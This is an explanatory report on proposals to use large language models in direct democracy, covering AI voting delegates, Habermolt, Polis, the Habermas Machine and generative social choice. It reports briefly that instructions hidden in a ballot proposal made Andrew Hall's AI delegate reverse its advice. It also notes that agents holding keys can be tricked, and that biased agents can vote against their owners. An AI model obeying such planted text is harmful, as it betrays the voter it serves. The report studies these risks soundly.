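# Using large language models to support direct democracy: the proposals and the obstacles

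## What direct democracy asks of voters, and what language models might change

In a direct democracy, citizens vote on policies themselves instead of only electing people to decide for them. In practice it works alongside elected government. In Switzerland and the US state of California, two of its heaviest users, legislatures pass most laws, but the whole electorate decides some laws and constitutional changes. Reading about, discussing and voting on each measure takes more time than most people have. Since 2018, researchers, engineers and hobbyists have proposed using artificial intelligence to do some of this work. Most of the recent proposals rely on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text how to read, summarise and write.

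### Referendums and citizens' initiatives

A referendum is a popular vote on a law or question, whoever called it. A citizens' initiative is a proposal that citizens put to a popular vote by collecting enough signatures.

In Switzerland, every constitutional amendment that parliament approves must go to a nationwide vote. Citizens can also force a vote on an ordinary federal law if they collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its publication. To propose a constitutional amendment of their own, they need 100,000 signatures in 18 months. *Direct Democracy* (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2023) counts about four voting days and fifteen issues a year, with an average turnout of a little over 40%. Years may pass between the signatures and the vote while government and parliament deliberate, according to *Popular initiative*, a page on the Swiss authorities' information site,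 ch.ch. To pass, an initiative needs a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's member states.

California adopted its system in 1911, in a revolt against railroad companies' control of the legislature. Citizens there can use initiatives to propose ordinary statutes as well as constitutional amendments. The Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* gives the current thresholds as 546,651 valid signatures for a statute and 874,641 for a constitutional amendment, which proponents must gather within 180 days. The legislature can put measures on the ballot too. The California Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, uses "referendum" more narrowly, for a vote to approve or reject a law the legislature has passed.

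Californians have voted on about 1,300 statewide measures since 1912. They have faced more initiative decisions than voters in any other state (Wagner 2026, *Feeling overwhelmed by your ballot?*). In each one, they vote yes or no on a fixed text. No committee amends the draft before the vote, and the legislature generally cannot amend an initiative statute afterwards unless the text allows it. A drafting mistake that voters overlook can therefore stay in force for a long time.

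### The California ballot of November 2024

California's ballot of 5 November 2024 carried ten statewide propositions, five from the legislature and five from petitions. They covered school bonds, the right to marry, climate and water bonds, the approval threshold for local bonds, forced labour in prisons, the minimum wage, rent control, spending by health care providers, funding for the state's health programme, and sentences for theft and drug crimes. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2024) has 143 numbered pages, of which 50 hold the official analyses and the arguments for and against, and another 65 hold the text of the proposed laws. Three of the measures were each longer than the US Constitution with all its amendments, about 7,600 words, according to democracy.community's *Democracy Is Not on My Ballot* (2024). Reading those three at 250 words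 a minute would take more than an hour and a half. Voters also had to decide on candidates, judges and local measures. The contents list of the 2026 *Official Voter Information Guide* shows fourteen propositions and runs to page 175.

Voters have to judge the arguments as well as read them. Proposition 4 in 2024 proposed to borrow $10 billion for water, wildfire and climate projects. Its opponents wrote in the guide that taxpayers would repay almost $2 for every dollar spent. The official estimate was about $400 million a year for 40 years, or $16 billion in total, which is $1.60 for every dollar. Proposition 34 was even harder to judge. Its title was about the spending of prescription drug revenues, and its restrictions applied only to organisations that met four conditions. Its opponents called it "The Revenge Initiative" in the guide and named the California Apartment Association, a landlords'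 group that few readers would have expected from the title.

The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a research organisation, regularly polls the state's voters. PPIC's *Reengaging Citizens in the Initiative Process* reports that nine in ten likely voters agreed that the wording of citizens' initiatives is often too complicated and confusing, and large majorities have agreed since 1998. PPIC's *California's Direct Democracy and Its Policy Outcomes* adds that in polls before the 2024 election, most voters thought there were too many propositions. It suggests that confusion may explain why many reliably Democratic voters rejected liberal-sounding measures, such as the higher minimum wage, but plain disagreement with the measures would have produced the same result.

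The political scientist Andrew Hall writes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that most voters he knows research the top of the ballot carefully, skim a few propositions, and then guess on the rest or leave it blank.

### Rational ignorance

Guessing can be a reasonable choice. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that people stay uninformed when the burden of learning outweighs what they can expect to gain from it, which is usually called rational ignorance. In a large electorate the expected gain is tiny, because one vote hardly ever decides the result. If the better outcome of a referendum is worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, then knowing for certain which side to choose is worth at most a tenth of a cent to her.

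The same sum raises the question of why anyone votes at all. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook answered it in 1968 with a short formula. A person votes when

P × B + D > C

where P is the chance that the vote decides the outcome, B is the benefit to the voter if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and C is the cost of voting. Duty can bring people to the polls even when P is close to zero. It is less likely to take them through 65 pages of legal text, since a ballot that someone fills in by guesswork counts as much as any other.

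The argument weakens if voters care about other people. If the better outcome is worth $100 to each of California's roughly 39 million residents, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth $3,900 to the public, and spending an evening with the guide seems worthwhile. Rational ignorance thus describes people who count mainly their own gains, or who doubt that reading the guide would improve their choice.

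An AI tool that explains a measure in two minutes reduces the effort of becoming informed, but it doesn't make a single vote more likely to change the outcome. A voter who had little reason to study the measure will also have little reason to check whether the tool described it correctly.

### How parties lighten the burden, and at what price

Representative democracy reduces the number of choices voters make. A party bundles its positions on taxes, schools, policing and other issues into one programme, and voters pick a programme every few years. Paid legislators then read bills, amend them in committee and try to make spending fit revenue.

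A voter who agrees with half of a party's programme has to accept the other half with it, and her vote does not show which half she wanted. Bundling can even produce a government when a majority of voters opposes each of its policies. In the invented example below, five voters each support the party, A or B, that they agree with on at least two of three issues.

| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Transport | Votes for |
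|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |

Party A wins the election by three votes to two. But three of the five voters prefer party B's policy on each of the three issues, so separate referendums would have adopted B's position every time. This is called Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisey Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties.

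*Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports some evidence that separate votes bring policy closer to public opinion. Voters increasingly think that parliaments do not reflect their views. However, Swiss turnout is only a little over 40%, so the results reflect the opinions of the people who take part.

A drawback of voting on issues separately is that voters can approve new spending in one measure and reject the tax to pay for it in the next, and nobody is responsible for reconciling the two. In California, if two contradictory measures both pass, the one with more yes votes prevails. This rule settles the legal conflict but doesn't ensure that the resulting policy is sensible.

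### Liquid democracy

Liquid democracy is an earlier attempt to let people vote on each issue separately without having to read about every one. Voters can vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to someone else. They can choose one delegate for health and another for transport, and can take their vote back at any time. Delegates can pass the votes they hold to other delegates. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, sketched a system of transferable votes in 1884, and the German Pirate Party later used liquid democracy for internal decisions, with software called LiquidFeedback.

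Delegated voting has had limited success. Delegated votes tend to collect around a few prominent people, which recreates a political elite. Voters still have to find somebody they trust on each subject and monitor what that person does. Participation can also be low. On a public platform in the German district of Friesland, no more than 500 citizens activated accounts, and only about a tenth of those accounts showed any activity.

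An AI delegate is a personal AI agent that would take the place of a human delegate. It would learn one citizen's views and, under that citizen's control, advise on votes or cast them. In principle, it could follow the citizen's views on every subject, whereas a human delegate has their own opinions and ambitions. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how the underlying models behave.

### What a language model does

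Developers first train an LLM on a vast quantity of text to predict the next piece, which is a word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model slightly after each attempt. They then train it further with example answers and feedback so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation and keeps to certain rules of conduct. Users need no programming skill, because the finished model can take in a document with a request in ordinary language, such as "explain what changes if this passes", and write a reply piece by piece. A fluent reply can still be false, and a summary can leave out important points.

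Democratic politics consists largely of producing and interpreting language, so researchers soon looked for ways to use language models in it. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) reviewed work from the year or so after OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023. They found four roles for the models: summarising, aggregating, representing and facilitating. Informing individual voters is a fifth role.

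The simplest use of LLMs here is to summarise public input. A government that consults the public may receive far more text than its officials can read, and even officials who read it all are likely to lose information and introduce their own biases when they summarise it. The Recursive Public project built on vTaiwan, a scheme that feeds public input into Taiwan's political system. Participants posted short statements online and marked which of the others' statements they supported. An LLM then extracted the main arguments and grouped similar ones. The exercise produced a list of priorities for AI policy, and a second round on one of those priorities produced a set of guidelines.

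Aggregation means turning many individual preferences or opinions into one collective result. An ordinary voting rule can only choose among options already on the list, but an LLM can draft a new one from what people write in their own words. Such a draft is called a consensus statement, and it is meant to win agreement from people who differ. This task overlaps with summarising because, as Lazar and Manuali point out, a summary that reduces many different views to a single output already works as a decision procedure.

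A model that represents a voter uses her earlier answers or other information about her to predict what she would choose on a question she has never answered. Researchers have tested whether such predictions could stand in for the person in a collective decision.

Some projects have used LLMs to facilitate the discussion before a decision. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, set up a chatroom in which an LLM questioned focus group members, asked follow-up questions and summarised the replies. The model then generated policy ideas, and the participants voted on them individually. In another project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, a chatbot interviewed people one at a time about a topic and condensed each conversation into a few values that seemed important to the person. Lazar and Manuali remark that reducing a whole conversation to a handful of values loses a great deal.

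Language models can inform voters without any new institution, because anyone with a chatbot can ask it about a ballot measure. Free Systems cites an estimate by Hall and two colleagues that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice. Hall expects voters to ask for information, such as a summary or the arguments on each side, and also to ask how someone with their values should vote. The latter request comes close to asking the model to represent them, even though they still mark the ballot themselves.

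There are four main views on these uses. Supporters of AI delegates, such as César Hidalgo, who proposed an "augmented democracy", think personal agents should vote on citizens' behalf so that citizens can take part in many more decisions. Others want models to combine citizens' written opinions into one position that people who disagree can accept. A more cautious group, which includes Lazar and Manuali, wants models to inform voters but stay out of the decision. Critics expect AI to make direct democracy worse by giving campaigns new ways to manipulate the result and giving voters a reason to stop thinking about the decision.

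## The view that personal AI agents should vote for citizens

Supporters of AI delegates want software to do most of the reading and voting that direct democracy requires of citizens. César Hidalgo, who builds websites that publish public data, first proposed this on 11 January 2018 and presented it that year in a TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*. He calls the idea augmented democracy. His FAQ page, *Augmented Democracy*, defines it as the use of digital twins to let people take part directly in a large number of decisions. A digital twin is a model of one person's preferences that uses stored data to predict choices the person has not made.

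### From augmented democracy to political proxies

Newspapers, social media and online voting gave people more ways to communicate, but Hidalgo thinks people still lack "cognitive bandwidth", the capacity to pay attention to many things. In his talk he gave the example of the US Congress of 2015 to 2017, which approved more than 300 laws. The House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, and few citizens could study even a fraction of these.

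Online experiments suggest that giving people more votes does not make them participate. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round of its Decide Madrid project, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Umberto Grandi, a computer scientist in Toulouse, reports in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) that only 8% of eligible voters took part when the city asked them about renovating one of its most important squares. He proposed "voting avatars" that would debate and vote for each citizen. But the turnout figures don't show that lack of time was the only reason people didn't vote. Some residents may have had no opinion about the square, which would have left an AI delegate with little to represent.

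Hidalgo's second argument is that an AI delegate would free voters from party programmes. It would be "a representative that represents only you", and could vote with the left on one issue and the right on the next. A country could then have "a senate that has as many senators as we have citizens". He also considers elected politicians vulnerable, because an interest group can take control of a representative or of how one is chosen.

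*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) presents a simplified version updated for LLMs. Every citizen would have an AI agent that reflects their opinions, ethical intuitions and preferences about how to spend public resources. The agents would form a "democratic swarm" that processes and votes on each legislative proposal.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal on 21 February 2026 for online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. Members face thousands of decisions, and most hand their votes to a few prominent delegates, which leaves them with little influence. Buterin suggested that a personal LLM could instead vote on each member's behalf, based on their writing, conversations and stated preferences. When unsure, it would ask the member and supply the relevant background. He called the idea that "AI becomes the government"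 dystopian, and wants agents to extend human decisions.

The fullest case for AI delegates in public elections is AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders. They write that representative democracy exists because "we can't all be in the room for every decision". Legislators can amend a flawed bill and vote again. But a popular ballot measure can fail because of a flaw in its wording, and its supporters may then wait years for another chance. If voters had AI proxies, officials could consult them continuously and offer many options. An earlier essay, Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), describes the ballot as a bottleneck that reduces a voter's many views to a few choices, and imagines a phone that continually votes in its owner's name.

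Schneier and Sanders also argue that equal access to an AI proxy could give poorer people, who tend to vote less, a more equal say. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) supports this for groups that make a long series of decisions under rules meant to share influence over time. When some voters were absent, influence became more unequal and people went more rounds in a row without a result they liked. When artificial delegates voted for the absentees, the fairness measures usually did not differ significantly from those under full turnout. This benefit depends on the delegates voting much as the absent people would have.

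The AI Frontiers essay also suggests that proxies could speak for children, animals and future generations when legislators deliberate. The case for these proxies is weaker, because animals and people not yet born cannot correct a proxy that misrepresents them.

### How an AI delegate would work

An AI delegate first has to learn what its owner thinks. Hidalgo separates active data, such as survey answers and corrections, from passive data, such as reading habits, purchases and social media activity. The owner would supply both voluntarily and could withdraw them at any time. The owner would also choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it whenever they liked.

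The agent then combines this record with the text of a bill to predict the owner's vote. It could also identify the parts of the bill the owner would reject and the data behind its prediction. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested such predictions on Brazilian voters and found them more accurate than assuming that people always prefer the programme of the candidate on their side of politics. However, drafters could use the text of a bill to manipulate the agent. Andrew Hall reports in Free Systems that his delegate reversed its advice after he hid instructions to it in a proposal.

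Grandi illustrates the remaining steps with a fictional citizen, Sylvia. Each morning she receives a list of the day's votes, which she usually ignores. Her avatar has already searched for opinions, consulted influential avatars and prepared her votes. When an issue interests her, she can read a summary of the avatar's reasons, with links to authors she trusts and a list of her past decisions. A yellow warning means that the vote conflicts with her earlier positions.

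One evening Sylvia finds that the avatar has suggested a vote against extra visas for refugees from Mars, based on dubious articles she had opened out of curiosity. She corrects it in a five-minute conversation, which also helps her work out her own view. The story is meant to show how correction works, but it also shows a weakness of passive data, since people often read things they disagree with. If Sylvia had ignored her messages that evening, she would not have noticed the mistake.

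### Advice, veto and autopilot

In the system Hidalgo describes in his talk, citizens can leave their avatar on "autopilot", tell it to ask before every decision, or choose something in between. These settings differ most in what happens when a citizen does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who casts the vote | If the citizen does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The citizen, after reading a recommendation | The citizen does not vote |
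| Voting with a veto | The agent, after giving the citizen time to object | The agent's choice counts |
| Unsupervised voting | The agent, without telling the citizen beforehand | The agent's choice counts |

Whether citizens need an agent to vote for them or only advice depends partly on how many decisions they have to make. Suppose a good summary lets someone decide on a bill in two minutes. The roughly 9,000 bills in Hidalgo's example would take 300 hours over two years, or almost three hours a week. The 300 that became law would take ten hours, or about six minutes a week. Advice might therefore be enough if citizens voted only on bills that a legislature had already passed. To vote on every bill and amendment, most people would need an agent that acts without them.

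Schneier and Sanders propose a middle course, in which the agent votes without asking when the owner's past behaviour clearly indicates a position and asks when it does not. The agent could also guess the owner's answers to practice questions and then check them with the owner. The results would show how often it needs to ask, and owners could decide how many mistakes they will accept. This works if the agent can tell when it is uncertain. If it is confident but wrong, it will vote without asking, and the owner may never find out.

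In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) warns that an agent holding someone's private key, the code that controls their cryptocurrency, could be tricked online even if its only task is to buy a coffee. He recommends limiting in advance what an agent may do alone, and requiring confirmation from a human, or possibly from an independent model, for the rest. A payment limit is easy to set because payments can be compared by amount. It is harder to say in advance which votes matter most to a person, since a minor-looking clause in a tax bill may affect her more than a famous constitutional question.

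For now, Hidalgo proposes only unofficial trials in universities, libraries and non-profit organisations, where the twins' predictions would start discussions without affecting policy. Writing before capable LLMs existed, he thought the technology was not ready and that the idea might seem obvious in 30 to 40 years. LLMs have since made it much easier for agents to interpret legal texts and converse with their owners. But his other reason for trials, that nobody yet knows when such collective decisions work well, still applies.

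### Populism, privacy and power

Models such as Lavi's face objections about populism, privacy and power.

Critics of direct democracy often complain that it rewards slogans and lets majorities act on anger. Lavi's model offers some defence, because an agent that processes a whole proposal can consider costs that a slogan leaves out. But the agent must also reflect its owner's opinions and social attitudes, and if it does so faithfully, it will vote for a populist measure whenever its owner would. Hidalgo accepts that crowds can develop a mob mentality, and he doesn't claim that they always decide better than experts. Grandi's story contains a more promising remedy, in which decisions with long-term consequences go through a long series of votes on improved proposals. This would exhaust human voters but not their agents. The protection against populism would then come mainly from the voting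 procedure, so a system that turned the majority's first answer into law would remain open to the objection, however good its agents were.

Many people publish political opinions, but they choose which ones, so they may still care about privacy. A delegate would need a much fuller record, including opinions they have told nobody. Hidalgo's twin might use a person's purchases, and Sylvia's avatar reads her emails. A teacher who is happy to discuss climate policy online may not want her pupils' parents to know what she thinks about abortion.

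Such a record could also help people interfere with votes. Grandi warns that data about voters' views and choices could make it easier to buy or influence votes, a danger that the secret ballot reduces. In his February post, Buterin called for cryptography to hide who takes part in a decision and what they submit. In March he described an "LLM shadow" of a person that could examine confidential information inside a closed system and reveal only its decision. Lavi's model would also need to keep voters' data private, because each agent would reflect its owner's political views and ethical intuitions.

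The objection about power is that whoever builds the agents could influence millions of votes at once. Hidalgo's answer is to avoid a single platform. His model is email, which runs on servers that belong to many organisations, with nobody in control of all of them. Each citizen would keep their data in a personal store, at home or with a provider of their choice, and algorithms would run on the data there to make predictions. Developers could also train the algorithms this way, without collecting everyone's data in one place. He admits that such a system would be harder to update and improve than a platform.

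This arrangement would spread control over the data, but the agents might still depend on a few underlying models. Buterin observes that the perhaps twenty large models behave more like three, since developers use the same data and train new models on the outputs of existing ones. A shared bias could change results even if each agent made few mistakes. Suppose that 52% of citizens support a measure. If one in ten agents on each side votes against its owner's wishes, support falls only to 51.6% and the measure passes. If the model is slightly biased against the measure, so that only supporters' agents make this mistake, at the same rate, support falls to 46.8% and the measure fails.

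### Habermolt, a working platform

Until 2026, most of these arguments were about hypothetical systems. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for their owners. By May 2026, when they wrote the study, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Each deliberation produces a consensus statement, and the agents do not vote on laws.

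An agent first interviews its owner and records what it learns in a memory, which it uses in every later deliberation. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the owner sets and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. In each one, it writes a short opinion on behalf of its owner, who may not know the deliberation exists. The owner can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, but the agent first conducts a longer interview with the owner on the subject.

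Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose consensus statements. Each agent then ranks the statements by how well they match its owner's values. The platform picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of options and uses chains of pairwise wins to settle circular results. If somebody adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of each earlier ranking until the agents update their rankings. Owners can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform recalculates the result immediately.

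In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys found that the interview gives the agent a great deal of influence. In their example, a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s, a parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also decides what to record and how to interpret a vague answer. The full study doesn't measure the size of these effects, but pollsters know the problem well, and it is more serious when the interviewer also casts the vote.

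The agents' opinions were more alike without a fresh interview. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the subject. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

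Two further results suggest that the similarity came more from the models than from the owners. Agents that people ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747). Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. This is a problem for Hidalgo's marketplace of algorithms, because citizens could choose among many providers and still get very similar delegates.

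The winning statements were often bland. Low and colleagues compared the platform's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two LLMs as judges. After considering each agent's profile and opinion, one judge preferred the platform's statements to a simple AI summary in 62% of clear comparisons, and the other in 93%. But the statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical usefulness, where a 2 means that a text gives a direction but doesn't name who should act or how. A single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether its text represented the participants, preferring it in 26% and 87% of comparisons. No participants rated the statements for this test, so it is weak evidence of whether people felt represented.

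Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. To encourage owners to check, the builders sent a weekly email about the action that an LLM judged most likely to misrepresent the owner. There is no way to tell from the platform whether the other 83 were satisfied or never looked.

The few corrections show what kinds of mistakes agents make. Some owners softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. The platform told agents to open with a clear claim and forbade words such as "however", which may have caused some of the overstatement. Rewriting did not always help. When one owner objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point but kept its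 conclusion in favour of world government, and the owner gave up.

A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects its future opinions. Opinions it has already submitted in similar deliberations stay the same unless the owner finds and changes each one, which takes more work the more the agent has done for its owner.

Low and Duys defend delegation when the people affected by a decision would otherwise have no part in it, for example when a tenants' committee considers a rent increase without consulting most tenants. An imperfect agent may be better for a tenant than having no voice, provided the committee does not treat the agent's opinion as the tenant's own.

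Proponents also think people would check their agents more often if the deliberations had real consequences. That is plausible for a small committee, where one person can change the result. In a national referendum, people would have as little personal reason to check their agents as voters now have to read the ballot guide. They could still use their veto, but in most cases the agent would vote unsupervised.

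## The view that models should combine citizens' written opinions into one position

An AI delegate might have detailed information about its owner's opinions, but in a referendum it could still only vote yes or no. Some people therefore think the problem is that the ballot records too little. A voter can't use it to support a measure's aim but object to one clause, or to say that the measure addresses the wrong problem. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the UK's 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only to stay in the European Union or to leave. A compromise might have had much more support, but it was not on the ballot. Supporters of this view want citizens to write down what they think and a model to combine their opinions into one position, since LLMs might be able to read a page from every voter.

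### The free-form ballot

The most ambitious proposal is a free-form ballot, on which citizens would describe their concerns and any solutions in their own words. An LLM would merge these texts into a single "Collective Views" document. Its author estimates that combining a hundred people's views might take five hours of human work but only minutes for a specialised model, and that many copies of the model could process millions of ballots within an hour. Voters could then compare the government's actions with the document. Legislators could also draft laws from it, which would leave lobbyists less influence.

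Opinion polls can already find the public's most common concerns from a random sample of 1,000 people. Reading every free-form ballot helps find the rare ones. A problem that affects one person in 10,000 would probably not come up in the sample, but about 100 people in an electorate of a million could report it. If those people live far apart, no local politician has much reason to take up their case, but the ballots would at least show how many of them there are.

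Critics of the proposal fear that uninformed voters would shape policy. Somebody who rightly complains that she can't get medical care may also want the government to pay for homeopathy and end vaccination, and if enough voters agree with her, their neighbours suffer too. To address this, the proposal would give every ballot equal weight and cap its length, to encourage people to use their limited space for things that affect them. The system would also collect grievances more than solutions. It would accept "My cost of living is too high" as stated, but treat "Taxes need to go down because my cost of living is too high" with more caution, because the voter may not be qualified to choose the remedy.

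People tend to know their own problems better than the solutions. But a cap only limits how much they write, and a voter can still use all of it to write about people she has never met. Collecting grievances also leaves someone else to choose the remedy. "My rent is too high" could be a reason to vote for the rent control measure on California's 2024 ballot, or against it if the writer thinks rent control discourages building. If a model or a legislature makes that choice, citizens are no longer voting on the policy themselves. The proposal also doesn't specify how a model should weigh conflicting opinions, and researchers have developed several methods for this.

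### Polis

Polis, free software that dates from 2012, asks people to react to each other's short statements, so nobody has to read and combine long texts. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes how it works. An organiser, often a public body, opens a conversation with some statements of its own. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can submit new statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and divides the participants into groups. The organiser then learns which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

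Ranking statements by their support across groups can give a different result from counting their supporters. Suppose Polis finds one group of 70 people and another of 30. Statement A has 66 supporters, 63 in the large group and three in the small one. Statement B has only 60, but they include a majority of each group, with 42 in the large one and 18 in the small one. An organiser looking for common ground would choose B.

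The vTaiwan project used Polis in a consultation on regulating Uber, and more than 33,000 people took part in a Polis conversation run by Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement. Polis's basic method doesn't need an LLM, though its developers have explored using one to moderate conversations and summarise the results.

The number of opinion groups that Polis reports depends partly on the software. Gelauff studied 119 conversations and found that Polis had reported exactly two groups in three-quarters of those with a recorded number. The program always chooses between two and five groups, so it will divide even a public that largely agrees. It also updates the groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more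 accurate, but the changes are a reason to be cautious about headlines that report "two camps".

Polis also selects which statements people see. The formula in use from 2018 favours statements that earlier participants agreed with, although a bug disabled it for a period in 2025 and 2026. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if they are otherwise equal. If a statement's opponents happen to see it first, its supporters may never see it. Organisers also influence what people see, since in about half of the conversations a moderator had to approve new statements before participants saw them.

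### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only pick out statements that participants have already written. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes new ones. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in groups of about five people:

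1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, the voting rule that Habermolt also uses, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
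5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. They criticise it in writing, the system drafts revised statements, and they rank those.

Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other. The experiments, run in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents in total, used models that are now far out of date, so the results are early evidence.

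To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the machine's and the mediators' statements summarised the opinions. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

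After the criticism stage, participants in three sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 percentage points (80% minus 20%). Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change among other participants, who only read and rated each other's opinions.

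The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. There was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from a minority of 39% to a majority of 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. Even so, the process changes opinion as well as measuring it, so a government that used it before a referendum could affect the outcome. The participants heard no expert testimony and the machine can't check facts, so their new opinions may have been no better informed than their old ones.

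Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the machine's voting rule, because the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements, which voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If just over half of the voters prefer the insulting one, it wins. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions carried at least their proportional weight in the machine's statements, but only on average, so a particular group's opinions could still carry less.

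Chooi and colleagues would give each minority a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters could block a statement if its members all preferred the same 70% of the alternatives. A group with 2% would need to agree on more than 98% of the alternatives. In the example, the members of such a group all prefer the 99 neutral statements, so they could block the insult. The researchers tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so it is not yet clear how real groups would use such a veto.

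A more basic objection is that deliberation should not aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be steered towards consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable text may defeat the purpose of the discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also set out where people disagree, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. People may also not want such a mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI, though the study did not test actual AI statements.

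Groups of five are also far smaller than an electorate of millions. A follow-up essay from 2026, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that a system seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. It suggests working in stages instead. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would next look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

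Combining opinions in stages can also distort the result. If every stage adopted the majority's view, a position could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. The machine is meant to produce compromises, so it might avoid this, but that would need to be tested. People would still have to read, write and come back for each round, a limit that Low and colleagues cite in their case for AI representatives.

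### Generative social choice

A single statement can hide disagreements that a government needs to know about. Fish and colleagues therefore use an LLM to write a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. The central idea of their approach is that the slate should represent groups in proportion to their size. They call the approach generative social choice, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

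With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 100 ÷ 5 = 20 people. A like-minded group of 20 is therefore entitled to one statement, and a group of 60 is entitled to three. A group of ten isn't entitled to one on its own.

The formal criterion is called "balanced justified representation". People can rate how well any statement captures their view, from 0 to 6. A slate meets the criterion if each person can be matched to one of its statements, with 20 people per statement, so that no group of 20 or more has a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if, for example, all its members would rate the same other statement 5 or higher but rate the one they got below 5. The same test applies at every rating level and to every possible statement, including ones nobody has written yet. This guarantees slightly less than one statement for every 20 people, because a slate can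 pass even if up to 19 members of a like-minded group get a poor match.

To build the slate, the model looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate highly, judged by the lowest rating among them. It adds the statement, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20. Fish and colleagues proved that the slate always meets the criterion if the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and finds the best statement each time. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), this was then the only method of its kind with a provable guarantee of representation.

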